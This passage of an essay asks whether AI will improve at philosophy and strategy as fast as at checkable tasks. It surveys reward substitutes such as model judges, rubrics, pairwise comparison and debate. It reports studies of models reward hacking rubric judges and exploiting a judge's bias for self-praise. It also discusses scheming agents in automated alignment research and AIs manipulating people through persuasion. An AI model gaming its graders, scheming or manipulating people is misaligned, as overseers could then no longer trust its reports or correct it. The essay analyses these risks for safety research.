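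The choice of training data raises a similar problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They measured efficiency with ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. If developers choose data by its effect on tests like these, they will keep whatever helps with checkable questions and won't notice if they throw away the text that would have helped most with philosophy.

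Lower loss may not mean faster progress in general. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of AI ability don't show the break seen in the loss. METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how well models use extra output tokens.

OpenAI's record suggests a way to compare direct transfer with the indirect route. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved a lot by GPT-6.2. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 must have come mostly from training after pretraining. Philosophers could grade unsigned essays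 by all three models. If checkable practice transfers, GPT-5.2 should do much better than GPT-4, whereas if philosophy depends mainly on the base model, most of the improvement should come after GPT-5.2. The result would be only suggestive, because training after pretraining also includes human preferences, and Mowshowitz mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured it.

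Timing could be a problem even if the indirect route works. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case AI could automate its own engineering before it improves at philosophy. Better base models would also help engineers, so philosophy could improve a great deal without catching up.

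### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, who has written about advanced AI for many years, has proposed a way to make transfer more deliberate. Bentham's Bulldog describes it as arguably the most promising plan for getting AI to do philosophy:

1. Train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions more than another, or care more about simplicity and less about fitting every observation.
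2. Test them all on checkable questions in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Ask the AIs that did best the questions nobody can check, and trust their answers.

The plan assumes that the best way to form beliefs about checkable questions is also the best way to form beliefs about questions that can't be checked, not that an AI will become good at philosophy by accident.

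Imagine two AIs that show how skill learned on checkable tasks could fail to carry over. The strict one drops any intuition that conflicts with a simple, successful theory. The cautious one does so only when someone could test the theory. Both drop the intuition that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones. Given 10,000 checkable questions, they will give the same answers and get the same number right, say 9,400, because their rules differ only where there is no test.

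Now ask whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Suppose the simplest theory that fits most of our moral judgements tells us to save as many lives as possible. The strict AI says yes. The cautious AI keeps the intuition that this would be murder and says no. If you began with even odds on which AI had the better rule, you should still have even odds, because

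odds after = odds before × (probability of these scores if the strict rule is better) / (probability of these scores if the cautious rule is better) = 1 × 1 = 1

Ten million more questions wouldn't help. You could choose the strict AI because its rule is simpler, but the plan was meant to settle, among other things, how much simplicity should count.

The test might also pick the wrong AI. A third AI that always kept its strongest intuitions would do badly in physics, so the plan would discard it. But its approach could be the right one in ethics, where intuitions may be most of the evidence. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that doing well on checkable questions might mostly require favoring simple theories that fit the data, while finding the right moral view might depend on starting with the right intuitions.

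The plan could still be useful. Suppose the constitutions differ on four yes-or-no rules, giving 16 combinations, and only two rules affect checkable answers. Testing could cut the 16 to 4. If the remaining four all gave the same answer to a moral question, it wouldn't matter which was best. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of several successful AIs for this sort of reason. However, the AIs might agree only because they had all learned from the same human writing. Testing could also remove some known biases, such as people's tendency to neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it.

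A reader on Forethought's site objected that people needn't judge an AI's philosophical reasoning only by its success on checkable questions. They can also ask how philosophy differs from fields with checkable answers, adjust for the differences, and consider whether the AI's rules seem plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog agreed to add philosophical questions whose answers people feel sure of. The reader called this an improvement but said it avoided how to decide which answers count as right.

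In the example, the addition would help only if people were sure about the surgeon. Asking whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun wouldn't distinguish the two AIs, since both would presumably say yes. If people are sure that the surgeon acts wrongly, they can reject the strict AI, but they are then relying on their own moral judgement. They have no confident answer to test with on the questions where they most need help, such as what they owe to insects or to AI systems.

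Another reader defended extrapolation with Bentham's Bulldog's own example of stars beyond the edge of the visible universe. We believe they still exist because a well-tested theory of physics gives no special importance to that edge, and the reader thought ethics was no different. The strict and cautious AIs could both use that theory to reach the same conclusion about the stars. Nobody has a moral theory that has passed similar tests, so the AIs could not settle the surgeon case in the same way.

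## Substitutes for a check

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that more than half of what people use language models for is open-ended work such as advice, explanations and stories. A program can't mark this work right or wrong, so developers have strong commercial reasons to find other ways of scoring it. They now have several, and premise 3 depends partly on how well these methods work.

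The leading companies reveal little about which substitutes they use. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for general helpfulness only briefly, to avoid reward hacking. Moonshot, another Chinese company, said in 2025 that its Kimi K2 model graded its own answers against written criteria during training. Moonshot said it kept the grader accurate by also training it on tasks with automatic checks. Most of the detailed evidence comes from experiments on much smaller models.

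### Comparing an answer with an expert's

One substitute keeps the answer key but lets a model do the marking:

1. An expert writes a reference answer to each question.
2. The model in training writes several answers of its own.
3. A model judge reads the question, the reference and the end of each answer, and decides whether the two answers match.
4. Training uses the verdict as the reward.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried this on college exam questions, sorted by a list of subjects that included philosophy. Simple rules could check fewer than half of the questions, because the rest had answers longer than a single term. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 15.0% right before training, 24.2% after training with a rule-based check, and 31.2% after training with a judge. Training on more questions made the model worse with the rule-based check but kept improving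 it with the judge.

The humanities gained as much as the sciences, rising from 15.2% to 35.6%. This need not contradict premise 2, because an exam question in the humanities has an accepted answer, which an expert had already supplied. The judge only had to check whether two answers meant the same thing.

A language model used as a judge can give credit even to answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed for this reason.

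For philosophy, the bigger problem is the reference answer. If the expert who wrote it is wrong about Newcomb's problem, a model that gets the problem right receives no reward, however good the judge is.

### Scoring the probability of the reference

The model's own probabilities can replace the judge. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer. Software then swaps that answer for the reference answer and measures the probability the model assigns to each token of the reference. Good reasoning should make the reference answer more probable.

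An early version, *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), rewards the probability of the whole reference answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) found the product too sensitive. Suppose a reference has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) after one piece of reasoning and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) after another. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, so the second piece scores five times as high, perhaps only because the model assigned a higher probability to a synonym of the first word. The averages are 0.54 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues therefore use the average and subtract the reference's score without any reasoning, so that the reward reflects only what the reasoning added.

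A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9 over seven tests before training on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics and 53.6 afterward, compared with 52.6 for training with rule-based checks. All seven tests have short answers that someone can mark right or wrong.

Long answers are much harder. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59, but a 500-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻²³, which is too small to use as a reward. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found that rewards based on plain probability stopped working on long answers, including written proofs. Taking the logarithm kept the numbers usable, but the model then cut its reasoning to almost nothing and ended up doing only about as well as one trained simply to predict the reference answers.

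A philosophy essay is a long answer, so this method would probably amount to imitating whichever essay the developer chose as the reference.

### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judge's task into smaller ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong model reads a question and its reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight. A judge then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

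reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

One of their questions is about a patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic. A formula gives a full dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the reference recommends about 150 over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm. The seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3. An answer that calculates 780 correctly and recommends giving all of it meets the criteria for using the formula (1.0) and the patient's data (0.7), so it scores 1.7/5.3, or 32%. Another criterion, with a weight of 0.7, requires both the steps of the calculation and the safer dose. A careless judge that gives credit for the steps alone would raise the score of this dangerous answer to 45%.

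Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. They tested the trained models on part of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| How the model was trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge with no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
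| Judge with a rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Judge with a rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, although a test scored by rubrics favors models trained with them. A model trained with rubrics on science questions also scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, on a multiple-choice science test than one trained with a plain judge. That gain is smaller but more convincing, because the test has an answer key.

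A year later, the same company, Scale AI, published a less encouraging study. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models with GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues had used. Periodically, they had three stronger models check the criteria for which a model had just begun to receive credit. In medicine, the share that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. The most common mistake was giving full credit for half of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example.

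A stronger judge cut that share to between 15% and 21%, but it couldn't correct flaws in the rubric itself. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained medical model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

Over 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. A rubric for the essay on insects might reward a definition of moral standing, some evidence about pain and a reply to an objection. An essay could contain all of these and still be terrible, because its quality depends mostly on whether the argument works.

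Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks exploitation by regularly grading the same answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, but concedes that the stronger judge isn't ground truth.

Better rubrics won't necessarily help philosophy more than engineering. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics also help in fields that already have checks, for example by penalising bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

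### Comparing answers with one another

Readers often find it easier to say which of two stories is better than to give either a mark out of ten. Motwani and colleagues train a model to write fiction on this basis:

1. The model writes several stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion.
3. Each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
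4. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion and give it half the total weight, so the model doesn't have long to find tricks that satisfy a fixed list.

Training with a fixed rubric stopped helping within a few hundred steps, but this method was still improving the stories after 1,000. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method used no human ratings in training, and no judge stronger than the original model.

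The rewards can't show this improvement, so someone outside the process has to judge whether the stories are getting better. In a group of eight stories, there are 28 comparisons and therefore 28 wins. Each story takes part in seven comparisons, so the average reward is 28/(8 × 7), or one half, however good or bad the stories are.

Self-critique is a similar substitute. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticises its answer using a written principle, rewrites it, and is trained on the new version. The model then compares pairs of answers using such principles, and its preferences become the reward for further training.

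Both methods depend on the model's judgment of quality. Epoch AI found that leading models prefer their own output to better work by people, and a judge's preferences may change if the judge is also being trained. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the model being trained compares pairs of its own successful attempts at programming tasks. Its agreement with an outside judge was mostly around 0.6 to 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and fell somewhat later in training. The model still got better at programming, but tests had already confirmed that both attempts in each pair worked, and no such test exists for two drafts of a philosophical argument.

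### Debate

Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge answers they couldn't work out for themselves. Two copies of a model defend opposing answers, each attacks the other's case, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. In training, the winner would get the reward. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help and 88% after reading a debate. Weaker models acting as judges scored 48% and 76%. The experiment shows that debate can help a judge, but it doesn't show that debate is safe to use as a reward, because the researchers selected persuasive arguments without training the debaters on the judges' verdicts.

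The debaters could also quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Philosophers have no hidden text to quote from. In the argument about insects, whoever brings up the robot vacuum cleaner may win if the debate stops there but lose if it goes another round. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical question, but a training run has to stop each debate somewhere.

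### What a noisy judge costs

All of these methods produce a score that is partly wrong. In the simplest case, the score is the answer's quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

expected quality = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, half of an answer's apparent advantage is real. If the error has nine times the variance, only a tenth is.

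Suppose a model writes 100 essays and the judge picks the one with the highest score. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the results would be:

| Variance of the judge's error | Average score of the chosen essay | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Equal to that of quality | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Nine times that of quality | 7.9 | 0.8 |

The worst judge gives its winner the highest score. Its choice is still better on average than an essay picked at random, which would have an average quality of zero. A developer can also reduce plain noise by paying for more judges. Averaging the scores of nine judges with independent errors would improve the third row's results to match the second's.

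Philosophers' errors are probably not independent, and two judges who share a mistake will agree and look reliable. Su and colleagues found near-perfect agreement between two model judges. Such agreement is reassuring when an expert has supplied the answer, but much less so when the judges have to work out what a good answer is, because both models learned from much the same writing.

Shared errors are also worse than noise because a model can learn what the judge likes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a third term to the score:

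score = quality + bias + noise

A biased judge favours any answer with a particular feature, and the model can exploit that bias much as it would a flaw in a software test. To show this, Wang and colleagues biased a judge by giving any answer that praised itself a bonus of 0.5, equal to the score an answer needed to count as successful. A small Qwen model that started at 42.8 on HealthBench rose to 47.4 when they trained it without the bonus and fell to 36.1 when they trained it with the bonus.

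In two of the eight settings, the model never exploited the judge's bias. It tended to exploit a bias sooner if the favored feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. On one set of tasks, it began exploiting a preference for certain words after 116 steps, but took 478 steps to begin exploiting a preference for self-praise, which good answers rarely contained.

If this pattern carries over to philosophy, a model would first learn to exaggerate features that good philosophy does have, such as careful distinctions and numbered premises. Graders would find this particularly hard to notice, because the essays would look more and more like good philosophy.

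### Where substitutes have narrowed the gap

Fiction is the clearest success. A story is largely meant to please its readers, so when 70.5% of comparisons go to the trained model, the readers are measuring something close to the goal. (They might still tire of its style after the hundredth story.)

In medicine, training with judges and rubrics has made small models better at answering patients' questions, at least by physicians' criteria. Many of those criteria rest on drug trials and on what happened to earlier patients, though they aren't ground truth. A developer who suspects that a rubric is wrong can look for that evidence, even if nobody measures patients' outcomes during training. The results also depend on the measure. The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge kept gaining on HealthBench until training ended, yet judges without a rubric preferred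 the original model's answers there too.

So substitutes work best where the judge's opinion is the goal, or where somebody has already tested that opinion against the world. Philosophy has neither advantage, except perhaps in ethics, if the right answer is whatever people would accept on reflection. Even then, the graders haven't done that reflecting yet. None of these experiments shows that a substitute makes a model's answers to open philosophical questions more likely to be true, and it isn't obvious how an experiment could. Long-range strategy has nearly the same problem, because a judge can assess whether a ten-year plan is coherent, but nobody will know whether it works until years later.

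### Climbing a ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog has a proposal for getting past the limits of human graders, called the "escalating ladder plan":

1. Human philosophers grade AIs on their philosophical work, and developers adjust the AIs until they are somewhat better than most philosophers.
2. Those AIs grade the next generation, which becomes better still.
3. Each new generation grades the one after it, for as long as graders can judge work better than their own.

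The graders are supposed to reward good reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusion. Developers could also build several ladders from different models and trust the answers that the ladders agree on.

Bentham's Bulldog bases this on the premise that people can recognise philosophy that is better than what they can produce. For example, it is easier to tell that Derek Parfit, an influential moral philosopher, did very good philosophy than to do it at his level.

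Experiments on fiction show that a model can pick out the better examples of its own work, as most writers can with their drafts. Motwani and colleagues had a model write several stories, compare every pair and choose the best. A stronger model preferred these choices to the same model's ordinary stories, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. The experiments don't show that a model can judge work that is better than anything it could write, which graders must do on every rung of the ladder.

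Readers of Parfit also know which of his arguments have survived decades of other philosophers looking for flaws in them. The first person to grade a new argument by an AI would have no such record.

Suppose each AI generation's grades have a correlation of 0.9 with the grades the previous generation would have given, and the differences are independent. After ten generations, the correlation with human grades would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. This drop might mean that the AIs had stopped making human mistakes, or that they had gradually developed their own. Human philosophers couldn't easily tell which, because by then the work would be well beyond what they could judge.

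Bentham's Bulldog doesn't claim that the plan is certain to work. Graders might at some point lose the ability to recognise work better than their own, though this would be a bit surprising given how many fields the pattern holds in. The ideal Kantian might also be as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, in which case ladders could extend forever in different directions without converging. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people with enough competence in biology can see that evolution is true, and philosophy may be similar. However, biologists could also check the theory against physical evidence such as fossils.

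The ladder could also lead to the wrong kind of philosophy. Carlsmith worries that AIs might not do human-like philosophy, and he calls a slightly inhuman way of extending human concepts to new cases "schmilosophy". He thinks this would often be harmless, because an AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty could still be honest in every case that matters. But small differences could matter a great deal in borderline cases, such as whether a very persuasive argument counts as manipulation. An AI on the ladder that preferred schmilosophy would grade it highly, and the next generation would learn to do more of it.

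### What a judge leaves out

All these substitutes try to do one thing, which is to evaluate an answer. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **A:** proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments
- **B:** evaluating the ones that exist
- **C:** updating a hidden state, in response to past ideas and arguments, that changes how one does both A and B

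Dai worries that machine learning might capture only B. He thinks A would be very hard to learn because there are too few examples, and C because nobody can observe the hidden state. A developer could train a model to evaluate arguments roughly as philosophers do, then have a computer search for the arguments the model rates most highly. Dai gives this some chance of working, but without a better understanding of metaphilosophy, he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that discarding A and C wouldn't lead to disaster, especially in the long run.

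The worry about A looks weaker than it did in 2019, because language models now propose large numbers of arguments and objections, many of them sensible. It is much less clear whether they propose the rare ideas that change a subject, but there are at least plenty of candidates to search through.

The worry about C has held up better, because most of these methods keep the standard fixed while the model changes. A reference answer never changes, and a rubric usually doesn't. Motwani and colleagues do change their criteria during training, but they chose the order beforehand, so the criteria don't change in response to anything the judge learns about fiction from reading a story.

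Philosophers' standards do change in this way. In 1962 many philosophers accepted that knowledge is justified true belief, so a rubric might well have made that definition an essential criterion. The next year Edmund Gettier published a short paper with counterexamples, now called Gettier cases, and most of them changed their minds. His argument changed what they counted as a good answer without any new data. A model trained on the 1962 rubric would have become very good at defending the old definition, and if it had produced Gettier's paper, the judge would have marked it down.

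## What the gap would mean for AI safety

Even if AI speeds up technology more than it speeds up philosophy and strategy, the result might only be better technology and the same unresolved philosophical disputes. To show that the gap is dangerous, Wei Dai's argument needs three more claims: new technology will confront people with choices that depend on ethics or strategy, some of the wrong choices will be permanent, and people will have to choose before their thinking catches up.

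Digital minds are an example. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) warns that people with misguided beliefs might hand the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat digital minds that deserve better. Suppose such minds become possible once technology has gained 40 units, and people need 8 units of philosophy to tell which of them are conscious. Without AI, at the imaginary speeds in the first section's table, philosophy gains 10 units by then, so people can tell. If AI makes technology ten times faster and philosophy only twice as fast, philosophy gains 2 units by then, and people have to guess. They could correct a wrong guess if the minds still ran on a few laboratory computers, but probably not if the minds already owned most of the economy.

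Dai gave other examples in the comments on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*. If technology ever lets people permanently lock in their values, many might do it to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology. Dai thinks technology is already advancing faster than wisdom in AI development, because some enthusiasts push AI forward believing it will automatically share their values. When a commenter asked why bad philosophy should be more pressing than, say, economic policies that only look good, Dai answered that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy.

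### How much do philosophical mistakes cost?

In an early reply to Dai, Paul Christiano argued that philosophical mistakes would do only modest harm over the next "subjective century". He accepted that poor philosophy does harm in some situations, such as when people weigh haste against the risk of extinction or try to bargain with one another. But he rejected an older view that people must settle many philosophical questions before they build AI, because the AI would lock in the answers. If the AI leaves those questions open, people can keep working on them.

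This is less reassuring if a subjective century passes quickly. The phrase presumably counts time as the thinkers experience it, so if AIs did most of the world's thinking at 100 times human speed, a subjective century would take one calendar year.

Dai didn't try to talk Christiano out of working on the control of AI systems separately from philosophy, and knew of no more productive way for Christiano to spend his time. But Dai worried that researchers who left out the philosophical difficulties would give policymakers, and one another, the wrong impression of how much a working method of control would solve.

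Carlsmith agrees with Dai that a good future probably depends on right answers about consciousness, decision theory and the nature of ethics. But he thinks people only have to take "the next few steps" well, without knowing the whole path or where it leads, because that has always been humanity's situation. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person. Some of those mistakes do great harm, but in his view they threaten humanity's whole future only if they send it permanently down the wrong path. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that the worst things it might do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are bad. And when a well-behaved AI is unsure about a philosophical question, it can often ask.

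Carlsmith allows for exceptions. Early decisions about settling space or governing a world with advanced AI could make some answers permanent, and an AI with the wrong decision theory could cause a catastrophe in a conflict or negotiation. So his disagreement with Dai is more about how many permanent mistakes could happen in the next few steps than about whether such mistakes are possible.

A commenter on Dai's 2019 post suggested that people might need only modest philosophical progress for a pretty good future, even if the best possible future is out of reach. Dai granted a significant chance that people could "just get lucky" in this way, but thought it unwise to rely on luck with stakes this high. This seems right, though it means the argument is about risk and doesn't predict disaster.

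### Correctable AI and careful overseers

Shah's hope in correctable AI rested on its overseers. They would know that their values could drift, because many AI safety researchers already think about this. They would tell the AI to be careful, and the AI would avoid corrupting them.

Dai asked whom the AI would answer to. Dai argued that companies compete for customers, so their AIs will probably do what users want, and then the users have to be careful too. If the AIs answer to the companies instead, the people who run them gain tremendous power, which would corrupt them in its own way. Shah agreed that the second possibility was a problem, but hoped that most of the power would lie with careful overseers and that governments would prevent ordinary users from doing much harm to others.

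Asking for guidance can also do damage, because a correctable AI in a fast-moving world might have to ask its overseer many questions, and some could change the overseer's values. For example, an AI might ask a tired official every day whether some new class of digital workers really needs legal protection. Shah replied that the same questions would presumably corrupt an official who thought of them alone, and that the AI could hold back the risky ones until it and the official had a theory of how values become corrupted. But the AI would have to know which questions were risky before it had that theory, and the rest of the world would have to wait in the meantime.

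Some people will also corrupt others' values on purpose. Shah saw this mainly as an incentive problem for policymakers. Dai wanted technical defences as well, such as an AI that can distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Another option was an AI that consults a model of idealised humans and so might later undo the damage. But Dai thought any corruption that happened before developers switched to such a design would probably last.

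Shah offered one piece of historical evidence for optimism. Over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has pushed people into situations their values couldn't handle. But he acknowledged a weakness in this evidence, which is that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted, we would have inherited those values and would think they were fine.

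### Would people notice?

The commenter who raised economic policy also doubted that people would give power to AIs they knew to be bad at philosophy, just as nobody would employ an AI as a mathematician if it couldn't do mathematics.

The comparison with mathematics supports Dai's position more than the commenter's, because people can check an AI's mathematics, while an AI that is bad at philosophy might still write essays that most readers admire.

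The commenter anticipated this and considered it the more plausible version of the worry, but thought it more productive to solve the general problem of training that rewards whatever looks good than to single out philosophy. That would be reasonable if researchers could confirm that a general solution works in philosophy. As with Shulman's plan, however, they could test it only on questions with known answers.

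People might also defer to AIs they don't fully trust because they have no time to do anything else. Dai has pointed out that the tree of arguments and replies grows exponentially. If every argument has three replies, ten rounds produce about 88,600 replies. An AI might write them all in an afternoon, but a philosopher reading 20 a day would need 12 years to finish them. A government that has to decide this month whether to grant digital minds any rights will be very tempted to ask the AI for its conclusion.

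### Automated alignment research

Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems want and do what people intend, is where bad philosophy could do harm soonest. Developers hope to hand over much of this work to AI, because AI may soon advance too fast for human researchers to keep up. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
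|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Making a model cheat on fewer tasks |
| Normal science | Experiments support an explanation, which makes new predictions | Training a model to write insecure code and finding that it misbehaves elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | A case that a new system is safe, before anyone has used it |

Carlsmith expects the work in the first two rows to be roughly as easy to automate as physics or biology. In some ways it may be easier, because researchers can run experiments on a model at computer speed and look directly at its internal workings.

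This has begun to happen. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had devised ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between a model's starting score and a perfect one, so a method that raised a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. On deception, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These results fit the argument from checkable feedback because the methods could be scored. But someone still has to judge whether a model that deceives less on a benchmark will be honest when it has something to gain from deception.

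Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, discuss judgements like that in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They imagine a series of AI agents in which each generation helps people decide whether the next one is safe. The decision rests on an overall estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every agent doing the research is honest.

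One reason is that training on human approval removes the mistakes that people can see. Suppose an agent's draft papers contain 100 mistakes, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training on the reviewers' verdicts removes 76 of those 80. The reviewers now find 4 mistakes instead of 80, and reasonably conclude that the work is far better. But the 20 mistakes they can't see are still there, so the share of mistakes that pass review has risen from 20% to about 83%.

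The agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Once somebody thinks of the problem, they can fix it in seconds.

Even if every paper is right about its own experiment, people can still combine the papers badly. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To put numbers on this, suppose you start with even odds and each paper makes safety twice as likely relative to scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case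 the papers tell you nothing and the odds are still even. The chance of scheming is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

or about fifty times higher. No paper contains an error for a reviewer to find. The mistake lies in treating ten papers as ten separate reasons, and nobody has a test that shows how far their assumptions overlap.

Scientists have recovered from serious errors of judgement before. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because the experiment that exposes their mistake could be the release of a dangerous AI. Carlsmith likewise argues that a company can retry a training run ruined by a reward hack, but may not get a second try if a reward hack ruins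 the case that a system is safe.

Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic that, without major conceptual breakthroughs, people can build AIs that do alignment research about as well as the best human experts. He thinks people need these AIs first and don't have to judge a superintelligence's work at this stage. They could then use huge amounts of automated experimental work to improve the ways of checking conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and test whether AI assistance helps. They could also train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still grade, and use the result to predict how well it will do on problems they can't grade.

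These experiments are worth running, but planted mistakes are ones somebody already knew how to make. An AI's natural mistakes may be harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem about practice tasks. If you train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, it can learn only as much about honesty as those tests measure.

Commercial pressure might help, because drug companies and many others also want AI that does hard-to-grade work well. Carlsmith worries that it could come too late, since companies may automate AI development first and turn to biology only near the end. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he agreed that research into more capable AI may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Another commenter thought Carlsmith had underestimated how much normal science depends on conceptual work, citing the very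 different numbers they had found for how long certain brain chemicals take to be reabsorbed. If such discrepancies are common, the experimental half of alignment research will also involve judgements that are hard to check.

So the philosophy problem and the control problem are harder to separate than Christiano hoped, at least if AIs do the research. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a November 2025 list of neglected risks, accordingly includes the need for philosophically competent AI in safety research.

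### Persuasion

A developer can find out within hours whether an argument persuades people by asking a thousand readers what they believe before and after reading it. Finding out whether any change brings them closer to the truth may take decades or be impossible. Because persuasion is easier to check than whether an ethical view is correct, AI should learn to persuade people about ethics faster than it learns to reason well about ethics, if verifier's law is right.

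Forethought points out that people are poor at judging whether a conceptual clarification clarifies anything or merely feels satisfying, so training AI on what they find helpful could easily favour persuasiveness over truth, even if nobody intends it.

As AIs become more persuasive, being convinced by them is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose an adviser's arguments convince you 90% of the time when the conclusion is true and 30% of the time when it is false. If you start at even odds, being convinced should make you 75% confident that the conclusion is true. Now suppose training raises those figures to 99% and 95%. The adviser is more convincing about both true and false conclusions, but being convinced should now make you only about 51% confident, even though it could feel exactly the same as before.

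People need a way to distinguish persuasion that works by giving reasons from persuasion that works by exploiting weaknesses, because if they distrusted every persuasive AI, they would lose the good arguments too. How to draw that distinction is partly a philosophical question. Carlsmith says that brainwashing is an obvious case of manipulation, but that people poorly understand many other cases, such as emotional rhetoric. No one, not even their parents when they were children, has been able to predict and control their reactions as well as an advanced AI might.

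Manipulation is Carlsmith's main exception to the view that hard philosophy can wait. He thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs ended up systematically manipulating people. An AI trying to avoid this often couldn't just ask a person, because the situation might involve a million bots interacting in ways it can't explain, or there might not be time. People will face the problem as soon as they work with very capable AIs, including those helping with alignment or philosophy.

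### What people propose to do

The proposals in this area rely on quite different parts of the argument.

| Proposal | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Pause AI before the gap opens | Neither transfer nor substitute checks will close the gap in time (premise 3), and the gap is dangerous (premise 5) |
| Build safe AIs first, then use them for philosophy | Premise 3 fails once people have safe AIs to help them, and few permanent mistakes come before that |
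| Fund AI for philosophy and clear thinking | Premise 3 describes neglect, which money can fix |
| Use AI mathematics on safety theory | AI is best where people can check it (premises 1 and 2), and theorems can answer some important safety questions |
| Postpone irreversible decisions | Permanence is what makes the gap dangerous (premise 5), and people can agree to wait |

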